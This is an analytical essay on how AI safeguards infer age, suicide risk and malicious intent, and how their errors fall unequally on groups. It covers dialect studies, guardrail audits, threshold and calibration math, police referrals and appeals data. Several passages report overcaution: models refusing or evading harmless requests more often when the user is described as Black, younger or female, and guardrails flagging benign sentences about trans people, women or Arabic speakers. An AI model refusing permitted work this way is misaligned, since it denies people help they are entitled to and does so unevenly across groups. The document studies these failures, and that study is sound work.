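Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English through toxic-bert, an older toxicity model. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged more of the African American English tweets. The dialect labels had been inferred by another model, and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Some may not have been, and the two sets differed in subject matter, so the gap can't be attributed to dialect alone.

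Chatbot users can also state their identity outright. In 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra found that the now superseded GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user's biography described someone younger, female or Asian American. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with dialect. They asked two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a biography describing the user as a Black, white or Singaporean male sales executive. Others had no biography but gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singaporean English) or Standard English.

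Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, most often when the user was described as Black. After adjusting for sentence difficulty, Haq and Saldías estimated that the Black biography raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with the white one. Refusals were rare when the prompt used dialect without a biography. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity sets off safety filters that dialect does not.

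Their counts support a weaker conclusion. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasive replies, such as a request for the full prompt, which look more like confusion than suspicion. Gemma gave 116 evasive replies to the instruction in African American English, 16 to the one in Singlish and 95 to the one in Standard English. It gave 630 to the Black biography, so leaving out the biography seems to matter more than using a dialect. The Black biography also received more evasive replies than the white and Singaporean ones, which averaged 424, and that difference deserves a follow-up. The test is weak evidence of how the model treats people who speak a dialect, though, because the researchers wrote only one line of the prompt in dialect and the rest in Standard English.

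Differences between languages can be much larger. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems, ranging from a list of offensive words to two recent families of safety model, in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences. For each language, the researchers used roughly 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it, and about 140 hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. In most languages, they ran the safety models on only a sample of the harmless sentences. The table gives the two largest models' results for three of the languages.

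| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| **Arabic** | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| **Hindi in Latin script** | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged harmless sentences least often in Hindi, but this was because they recognised so little of the language. They also missed far more hate in Hindi than in other languages, so false positives alone are a misleading measure of how well the models treated Hindi speakers. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged harmless sentences more often than in any other language and missed more hate than in any except Hindi.

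A larger model improved the detection of hateful sentences much more in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard averaged 0.81 across nine languages, up from 0.65 for the small version. Arabic scores rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and Hindi scores stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 on the same Arabic sentences and 0.92 on the Hindi ones, using a slightly different measure, so the sentences were clear enough for people to judge.

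These error rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless sentences were chosen to be confusing. Also, developers built the safety models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. All three researchers run or advise a company that detects harmful behaviour in conversations, so they have an interest in showing that judging by wording fails. But they used public test sentences and released their code, so others can check the results.

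### Text about a group

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, used sentences from the public web to audit four filters that developers use to remove unwanted text before training a model, and three guardrails, which check the messages going into or coming out of a finished chatbot. All three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people, and sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people, and 30.1% of those about women and 19.4% of those about men. It flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

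These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are far higher than a typical user would encounter. The sentences also differed in more than the group they were about. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women but 47.3% of those about men. If more of the sentences about women came from sex adverts, a guardrail that responded only to sexual content would show a similar gap. The Central American figure is so extreme that many of the sentences behind it may have come from the same sort of web page.

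Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. This doesn't mean that 91.3% of all flags were mistakes, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were weighing the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, not judging whether it was safe.

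*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers, using sentences that differed only in the group named to separate the effect of the group from that of the wording. The sentences came from 421 HateCheck templates, each available for seven groups. For all four models, the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless ones was above 95%.

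On the full test set, one of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes on sentences about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other six groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the apparent bias against mentioning Black people was therefore a problem with reclaimed slurs. To fix this for the Black users who write them, the provider needs more examples of how people use these words among themselves. More neutral mentions of the group would do little to help.

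Wang and Song's result also casts some doubt on the gaps that Stranisci and colleagues found, since Stranisci and colleagues did not hold the wording fixed. It doesn't refute those findings, because Wang and Song tested different systems and much simpler sentences.

The models still missed hate speech about some groups more often than others when the wording was the same. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the difference was 4.4 points. The models' explanations suggest that they were more likely to treat hatred of women as personal dislike. For example, they classified "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as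 a protected characteristic. The gaps fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, though the decreases could be due to chance. With this definition, which didn't mention immigration status, Hy4 Preview missed more hatred of immigrants than before.

GLM's response to a death threat is more worrying for a safeguard meant to detect intent. The model described a statement about murdering "that woman" as hyperbole caused by frustration, but it called the same words about a trans person an explicit threat of violence. This is a single example from a hate-speech test, so it can't show how often a violence detector would make the same mistake. A provider could measure that by changing the targeted group in a set of realistic threats.

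### Credentials instead of guesses

Some providers have begun to ask certain users in security and biology for credentials. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity to use its models for security work with fewer interruptions, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only tier. In biology, OpenAI has offered a less restricted model to some vetted life-science customers, and Anthropic has exempted some vetted customers from its biology filters.

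A provider can check a credential far more reliably than it can read intent from a message. But a passport or work contract only shows who someone is or who employs them, not what they will do with an answer. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. (Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the source.) Any vetted-access programme would have admitted a scientist with that job. Vetting can still help, because malicious users are probably rarer among verified professionals than among anonymous accounts, and people who have given their name can expect to be traced. A provider still has to watch for stolen accounts and insiders.

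Many people with good reasons to ask can't get the credentials. Students are still learning the work that would qualify them. Independent researchers may find serious flaws in software without an employer to vouch for them, and some publish under a pseudonym to avoid being sued. Members of community biology labs have no university affiliation. Others live in countries that the provider doesn't serve, or hold documents that its verification company doesn't accept. A volunteer who maintains a free software library used by a large bank may fail to qualify without the legal help that the bank's security team has with its application.

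Vetting can therefore replace a bias based on wording with one based on institutions. The institutional bias is harder to detect, because people who never apply leave no record of a refusal. A provider could check for it by counting applications and approvals by country and type of employer, and comparing those counts with the number of people known to work in the field in each group.

For some security work, the provider could check directly whether a user has permission. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already make applicants prove that they control a site, for example by placing a code on it. A chatbot provider could require the same proof before helping to test a site, and a student with a small website would pass as easily as a bank. This wouldn't work for software that the tester doesn't own, or for most biology, where there is no owner to ask. An institution's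 biosafety committee can approve a project, but people outside institutions would again be left out.

### When to tell the police

The most serious response to an inferred intent is to report the user to the police. A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, brought close scrutiny to how OpenAI makes that decision. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for violating the company's policy, but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people and then died by suicide. Five victims were pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm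 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The software had therefore picked out the right account, and people decided not to refer it to the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the law firm Edelson, which has called on OpenAI to disclose what it knew, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police. Under OpenAI's published rule, quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), the company could refer an account if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning.

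OpenAI had reasons to set a high threshold for referrals. A spokesperson quoted in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* said the company had to balance privacy with public safety and that overly broad referrals could cause distress. An unexpected visit from armed officers can frighten a teenager who was only venting, and could be dangerous if the teenager is in crisis. Because mass attacks are so rare, most people flagged by even a good detector would never have carried one out.

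However, requiring imminence excludes danger that builds up slowly. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who sensed the danger in June could still have concluded that nothing was imminent. In the letter to the minister, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a means and a time in the chat, and that the company would refer the June account under the new criteria. Yet the policy that OpenAI published in April 2026 still uses the phrase "an imminent and credible risk". If the June account would now be referred, reviewers must be reading "imminent" more loosely than before.

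According to O'Leary, the work on the criteria took place several months before the letter, so OpenAI may have begun to loosen them before the attack. The letter doesn't say whether anyone re-examined accounts that staff had already reviewed and closed. A provider that lowers its threshold should reopen such cases, starting with those that reviewers disagreed on.

The shooter evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the shooter's name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A ban removes a person's access, but the provider can then no longer monitor them unless it recognises them elsewhere. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, which will mean collecting more data to link accounts, including those of people banned by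 mistake.

The outcome alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have called the police. Nobody outside the company knows how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 and led to nothing. The content of the chats is also uncertain. In September 2026, Mother Jones magazine published what it said were the shooter's conversations, but The Canadian Press notes that the article doesn't disclose its sources. It is also unclear what the police would have done. They might have known about weapons or earlier calls to the home, which OpenAI could not see, or they might have found no grounds to act. If Edelson's account is right, the disagreement among the reviewers is stronger evidence against the old rule than the outcome is, because it doesn't depend on hindsight.

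OpenAI now refers users to law enforcement more often than a rule limited to rare emergencies might suggest. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that figure. The number is tiny beside more than a billion weekly users, but without earlier figures we can't tell how much the looser criteria changed practice. We also can't tell from it how many of the people referred were dangerous.

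The company has also added steps short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These steps do less harm to people wrongly flagged, though the crime novelist's account could still be paused. OpenAI is also working to restrict weapons information for users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. An adult wrongly predicted to be a minor would then face the same restrictions.

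Looser criteria also give reviewers more to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content it receives. Reviewers can correct some of the software's false positives but never see the threats it misses. If OpenAI's detector is as weak in Arabic or romanised Hindi as the open models are, fewer threats in those languages will reach anyone who could call the police. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. They would be much more useful if they included the number of accounts reviewed and referred to the police in each language, and what the police found.

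## Choosing a threshold and what follows a flag

People who plan an attack are much rarer than minors, so a flag for malicious intent is usually less likely to be correct than a flag for age, even if the intent detector wrongly flags a smaller share of users. A provider has to estimate how often each kind of flag is correct before deciding what it should trigger.

### One million users

Suppose a service with 1,000,000 users runs three safeguards.

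- **Age:** 8% of users are minors. The safeguard misses 12% of them, the rate that The Decoder and others reported for OpenAI's system, and flags 5% of adults.
- **Acute risk:** 0.15% of users are at risk of suicide this week, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of planning or intent. The safeguard catches 90% of them and flags 1% of everyone else.
- **Malicious intent:** Ten users plan to hurt someone. The safeguard catches nine of them and flags 0.1% of everyone else.

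The other figures are invented.

| Safeguard | True cases | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | 80,000 | 70,400 | 9,600 | 46,000 | 60% |
| **Acute risk** | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| **Malicious intent** | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The intent detector has by far the lowest false positive rate, but more than 99% of the people it flags are harmless. It screens almost a million harmless users, so even one mistake in a thousand produces about 1,000 false positives, compared with nine true cases.

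For half of its flags to be right, the intent detector could wrongly flag only nine people, or about one harmless user in 111,000. A provider would struggle to confirm a rate this low, because to be 95% confident of it, testers would have to run the detector on about 333,000 harmless users without a single false positive.

### What each mistake costs

Whether a flag is good enough to act on depends on what the action does to people. Let *p* be the probability that a user has the attribute. Acting brings a benefit *B* if the user has it and does harm *H* if the user doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. The expected benefit is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

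*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same rule from the costs of the two kinds of error. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of both costs. If missing a minor is four times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The provider should then restrict a user who has a 30% chance of being a minor, even though that user is probably an adult. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank declining a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

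People disagree about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for tools that predict reoffending, which put the harm of a missed case at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false alarm. Under the formula, those estimates imply thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. A provider also has a reason to misjudge the harms in its own favour, because it may be sued for failing to flag a minor but usually faces only a complaint for wrongly restricting an adult.

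Each possible response to a flag has its own threshold. In this table, each response includes the gentler ones above it, and the benefits and harms are invented.

| Response to suspected suicide risk | Benefit if at risk | Harm if not | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gentler reply with a helpline** | 50 | 1 | 2% | – |
| **Alert to a trusted contact** | 80 | 20 | 20% | 39% |
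| **Police sent to the home** | 100 | 100 | 50% | 80% |

If the provider knows only that the crisis detector flagged someone, the probability that the person is at risk is 12%. That is enough to justify a gentler reply but not an alert, and far from enough to justify sending the police. Doctors also use a low threshold when a test is cheap. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which screening a patient for diabetes is worthwhile once the risk passes 1.5%.

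The last column matters because a gentler reply already provides much of the benefit. Sending an alert as well adds 30 units of benefit for someone at risk and 19 units of harm for someone who isn't, so it is worthwhile only when the probability that the user is at risk is above 19 / (19 + 30), or 39%. A provider that compares an alert only with doing nothing would start sending alerts too early, at 20%.

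A flag for malicious intent might justify a clarifying question or a less detailed answer. Banning everyone flagged would remove 1,000 harmless users to stop nine dangerous ones, who could open new accounts. Human review helps but can still leave many false positives. If reviewers confirmed all nine true cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, only 15% of the 59 confirmed cases would be real, which is too weak a basis for a police report.

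The formula also assumes that acting helps the people who have the attribute. For the suicidal 14-year-old in the earlier test, whose abusive father would have received the alert, *B* is negative. No probability is then high enough to justify the alert, even with a more accurate detector.

### When a score of 80% means 26%

A threshold of 20% works only if about 20% of the users who score 0.2 have the attribute. Scores with this property are called calibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that developers can use simple formulas to adjust a calibrated model's threshold when the base rate or the seriousness of each kind of error changes. It adds that the usual thresholds often perform badly with an uncalibrated model.

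Models often learn from data in which the attribute is far more common than it is on the service. Suppose a developer trains an age model on equal numbers of minors and adults, and it gives a user an 80% probability of being a minor, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a service where 8% of users are minors, Elkan's correction multiplies those odds by 8/92, which gives a probability of about 26%. For the intent detector, where ten users in a million are dangerous, a score of 99% from balanced training data corrects to about 0.1%.

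The correction assumes that the minors and adults in the training data resemble those on the service. If they don't, the provider can try many thresholds on labelled cases from its own service and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. It should also look at individual scores, because the 12% for acute risk is an average over everyone flagged. That group may include some users at 70% and many at 3%, who need different responses.

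### One rule, two groups

A threshold can burden groups unequally even when a flag is equally reliable for all. Suppose 8% of users in group A are minors and 16% in group B are, perhaps because the service is popular in group B's schools. The safeguard misses 12% of minors in each group, and 60% of the users it flags in each group are minors.

Among 100,000 users in group A, the safeguard catches 7,040 of the 8,000 minors. If those minors make up 60% of the flagged users, the safeguard also flags about 4,690 adults, or 5.1% of the group's 92,000. In group B, it catches 14,080 minors and flags about 9,390 adults, or 11.2% of 84,000. An adult in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be put in the teen version.

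Chouldechova gives the general formula, where *p* is now the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the safeguard makes no false positives. If the provider instead held both error rates equal across the groups, flagging 5% of adults and missing 12% of minors in each group, 60% of flags would be right in group A and 77% in group B.

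Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

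Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the attribute get the same average score in both groups, and people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or the prediction is approximately perfect.

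Different base rates don't explain every gap in error rates, and an auditor can use the formula to check whether they could explain a particular one. In the invented service with 100 users, the safeguard wrongly flagged adults in group B four times as often as adults in group A. If 8% of group A were minors, base rates alone could explain that gap only if about 26% of group B were minors. The auditor could then find out whether group B's share is that high.

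A better model also reduces the harm. If 90% of flags were right instead of 60%, the false positive rates would fall to 0.9% in group A and 1.9% in group B. Adults in group B would still be about twice as likely as those in group A to be wrongly restricted, but it would happen to far fewer of them.

The base rates can be wrong. The COMPAS data count new arrests rather than new crimes, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded rate is too high. Recorded rates of vulnerability have a similar problem when hospitals record self-harm less completely for one group.

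### Separate thresholds

A provider could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for group B, but it would then miss more of group B's minors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) show in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that this kind of trade-off is general. If all mistakes of a given kind are equally harmful, a single threshold for everyone gives the best overall result, but equalising false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each group.

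"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" used data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to study a rule that detained the 30% with the highest risk. Under a single threshold, the rule detained 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, and 14% of the white ones. Equalising those rates would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. The effect of equalising error rates in an age or crisis safeguard could be larger or smaller, since it depends on how the scores are distributed in each group.

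Equalising the wrong quantity across groups can harm people in every group. In the diabetes example, 76% of White patients and 88% to 93% of Asian, Hispanic and Black patients are above the 1.5% threshold. To screen every group at the same rate, doctors would have to test some White patients who don't need it and skip some patients in the other groups who do.

A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, which is a good reason to consider it fair, but its fairness also depends on the scores and on how one values the outcomes, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. For example, a crisis detector that can't read Hindi in Latin script might give everyone who writes it a score of 0.15%, the average risk. Those scores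 would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody would reach even the 2% threshold for a gentler reply, so the safeguard would miss every case among them.

A false positive can also do more harm to some people than to others. An adult with a passport can reverse a wrong age flag in minutes, while one without any document may be stuck with it. This is an argument for a higher threshold or, better still, a way to appeal without a document.

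*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) argues for separate thresholds for each group over methods that use group membership only during training. Separate thresholds preserve the ranking of people within each group, do not harm members of the disadvantaged group, and let policymakers see the exact tradeoff. However, the paper acknowledges that some people may consider separate thresholds discriminatory in themselves.

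The main legal objection to setting different thresholds for different ethnic groups is that users with the same score would be treated differently. If a provider restricts only one of two such users because of ethnicity, that is direct race discrimination, which UK law doesn't let the provider justify as proportionate. The provider would also need to know or guess each user's ethnicity before every decision. Labels estimated for an audit would become part of the safeguard, and a user with the wrong label would get the wrong threshold.

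A less risky option is to recalibrate the scores separately for each language, which the provider can observe directly, and then apply one threshold to everyone. A given score would then indicate about the same likelihood in every language, and the standard would stay the same. The provider might still have to justify any remaining disparity, because language is closely related to ethnicity. Another option is to limit the disparity while training the model. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) develops a method for doing this when the provider has only a probability that each person belongs to a group.

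### When the system has no answer

Some users will get no usable score because the account is new, the recording is too noisy or the model refuses. If the lack of a score is unrelated to the trait being inferred, the best available estimate is the base rate. On the invented service, 8% of users are minors, so restricting users without an age score by default makes sense only if failing to restrict a minor is at least 11.5 times (92/8) as bad as restricting an adult. If 20% of new account owners were minors, a ratio of four would be enough to justify restricting them.

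OpenAI's default to the teen version therefore implies that the company considers treating a minor as an adult much worse than the reverse, or believes that accounts with little information often belong to minors. The same reasoning rules out intrusive defaults for rarer attributes. At a base rate of 0.15%, alerting a contact whenever the crisis detector failed would be justified only if the benefit were more than 660 times the harm.

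Defaults can also create a gap between groups even when no prediction is wrong. If a voice check fails more often on one accent, adults with that accent will get the teen version more often, though the model never judged them to be young. An audit has to count these users, and the voice tests by Stewart and colleagues showed that how they are counted can greatly change an error rate.

Providers have options between doing nothing and imposing the full restriction. TikTok's new system for finding under-13s in Europe sends flagged accounts to specialist moderators instead of banning them automatically, according to a Reuters story in MEXC's *TikTok to tighten age checks in Europe as regulators ramp up pressure* (2026). A chatbot provider could block only sexual roleplay for users just above the threshold and reserve the full teen version for higher scores. Adults wrongly flagged near the threshold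 would then face a much lighter restriction.

### Notice and repeated checks

Users can contest a flag only if they know about it. OpenAI emails adults it moves to the teen version, but if a provider makes answers more guarded without telling users, they are less likely to notice the safeguard, and many will think the chatbot has got worse. A useful notice includes what the system inferred, what has changed and how to object. When the provider suspects malice, it can leave out the signals that led to the flag, since an attacker would use them to avoid the next one.

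Letting people retry a check helps those who failed because of bad lighting, but it weakens the check. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in its *Compliance update* (2026) that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same age check, although good practice is no more than five. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 12% of the time and each attempt is independent, 47% of 15-year-olds will pass within five attempts and 72% within ten. In practice the increase is probably smaller, because a face that looks young in one selfie usually looks young in the next.

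After a parent reported a child, some platforms also let the child repeat the face check they had already passed. eSafety wants platforms to move to a stronger method in these cases, such as a bank or ID check.

Repeated predictions make adults more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a provider reassesses every account monthly and each new prediction wrongly flags 0.5% of adults, about 6% of adults will be flagged at least once in a year, assuming the errors are independent. A provider that reports only the error rate per prediction greatly understates the risk to an adult who uses the service for years. Requiring two flags a few weeks apart would reduce this risk, but it would also delay protection for real minors.

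### What appeal figures leave out

eSafety's *Early days early insights* (2026) calls for appeals that are fair, accessible, transparent and able to cope with higher demand. In the EU, robust appeals are a core duty of online platforms, and failures can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Appeals are also the main source of published data on mistakes, but they are a poor way to count them.

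Anthropic publishes unusually clear figures for banned accounts. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in Anthropic (2025) and a later update.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January–June 2025** | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% | 0.1% |
| **July–December 2025** | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.1% |
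| **January–June 2026** | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.4% |

Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including use from an unsupported country, so these figures are not error rates for inferred intent. Appeals also leave the total number of mistaken bans very uncertain. Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes in early 2026 if every unappealed ban was correct, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true number is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open another account instead. The rise from 3% to 11% is equally hard to interpret, because it could reflect more mistakes or more careful reviews.

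Other published figures use different denominators. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. TikTok cites a lower figure as evidence of accuracy, saying it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in late 2025. But that is a share of all removals, most of which may never have been appealed, so it can't show that the other 95% were correct. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* had already described the outcomes of appeals as the relevant measure of its automated moderation.

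Independent reviewers find more mistakes in the cases that reach them. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the content. For suspended accounts the figure was 35%, based on fewer than 150 decisions out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. In most of the others, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decides such cases for the user by default. Counting the defaults from all types of dispute as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%.

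These figures don't cover age or crisis flags, where the undercount may be worse. On the invented service, the age safeguard wrongly restricts 46,000 adults. Suppose 80% of them read the notice, half of those send a selfie or document, and 90% of those who do so pass the check. The provider then corrects 16,560 accounts and concludes that 14% of its flags were wrong, when the true share is 40%.

The adults most likely to drop out are those who have no accepted document, or who fear linking their legal name to months of chats about an illness, their sexuality or their immigration status. If wrongly flagged adults in group B corrected their accounts half as often as those in group A, group B's false positive rate of 11.2% would look nearly equal to group A's 5.1% in the appeal data.

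Someone wrongly flagged as suicidal or malicious has no document to send with an appeal. The reviewer can only reread the same conversation, so a rejected appeal may mean that two people misread it in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. This shuts out anyone who has lost access to that account.

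Appeal data also leave out minors the system failed to flag, even when someone else reports them. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, reported 35 TikTok accounts whose owners had said they were under 13 (*TikTok 'bans' children under-13, but did nothing on 97% of the accounts*, 2026). TikTok removed one and rejected all of the organisation's appeals about the rest. Because those 34 accounts were not removed, statistics on restored accounts would not count them as mistakes.

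Complaints to a regulator have the same weakness. eSafety had received few submissions about people aged 16 or over being wrongly blocked, so it judged that the problem did not appear to be widespread. But a 17-year-old who loses an account may not know that the regulator takes complaints.

A provider could better estimate its error rates by paying a random sample of flagged and unflagged users to prove their age by whichever method they prefer, and publishing how many in each group declined. It could also have new reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, without telling them the original decision.

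## Finding group labels for a bias audit

A provider can learn how often its safeguard is wrong by paying a random sample of users to prove their age. To learn whether the mistakes affect one group more than others, it also needs either those users' group labels or a test that works without them.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask users** | Error rates by the group that people say they belong to | People who answer may differ from people who don't |
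| **Link to records** | Error rates for everyone who can be matched | Records omit some people, and matching needs a name and other details |
| **Impute labels** | Estimated error rates for most users with a known surname and address | Wrong labels distort the gap |
| **Send paired prompts** | Whether a name or dialect changes the response | The result doesn't show how many real users are affected |

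### Asking users and linking to records

People know their own ethnicity best, but few report it when asked. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) says that LinkedIn invites its US members to report their race and ethnicity, and about 6% have done so. On the invented service with a million users, 6% would be 60,000 people, including about 55,200 adults. The age safeguard wrongly flags 5% of adults, so it would flag about 2,760 of these, which is enough to compare large groups. The intent detector would wrongly flag only about 60 respondents. A group that made up a tenth of respondents would have about six of these errors, so only a very large difference in error rates could be distinguished from chance.

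The people who answer are also unlikely to be typical. An adult who distrusts the company may ignore both the survey and the invitation to appeal. LinkedIn tried to correct for this with propensity scores, which estimate how likely each member was to respond. The corrected figures gave the right direction of bias, but their size was hard to calibrate, and LinkedIn would have had to refit the correction for every AI system it tested. A paid random sample with a high response rate could be more useful than a much larger group of volunteers.

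Some public records, such as North Carolina's voter file, contain self-reported race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) combined that file with average car insurance premiums to study 1.85 million voters. A chatbot provider could match its users to such a file only if it knew their names and other details, such as a birth date or address. Because the file covers only registered voters, it could help compare how often an age safeguard wrongly flags adults of different races, but not how often it misses minors.

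Xin and colleagues point to another arrangement, which a UK government body has promoted. A trusted third party holds the demographic data and makes the comparison, so the company never learns any individual's race. Users might tell the third party things they would not tell a chatbot company, but someone still has to collect the data.

### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt audit sends the same request twice and changes only one cue, such as the user's name or dialect. Economists have long used this design to study employers. In an American experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

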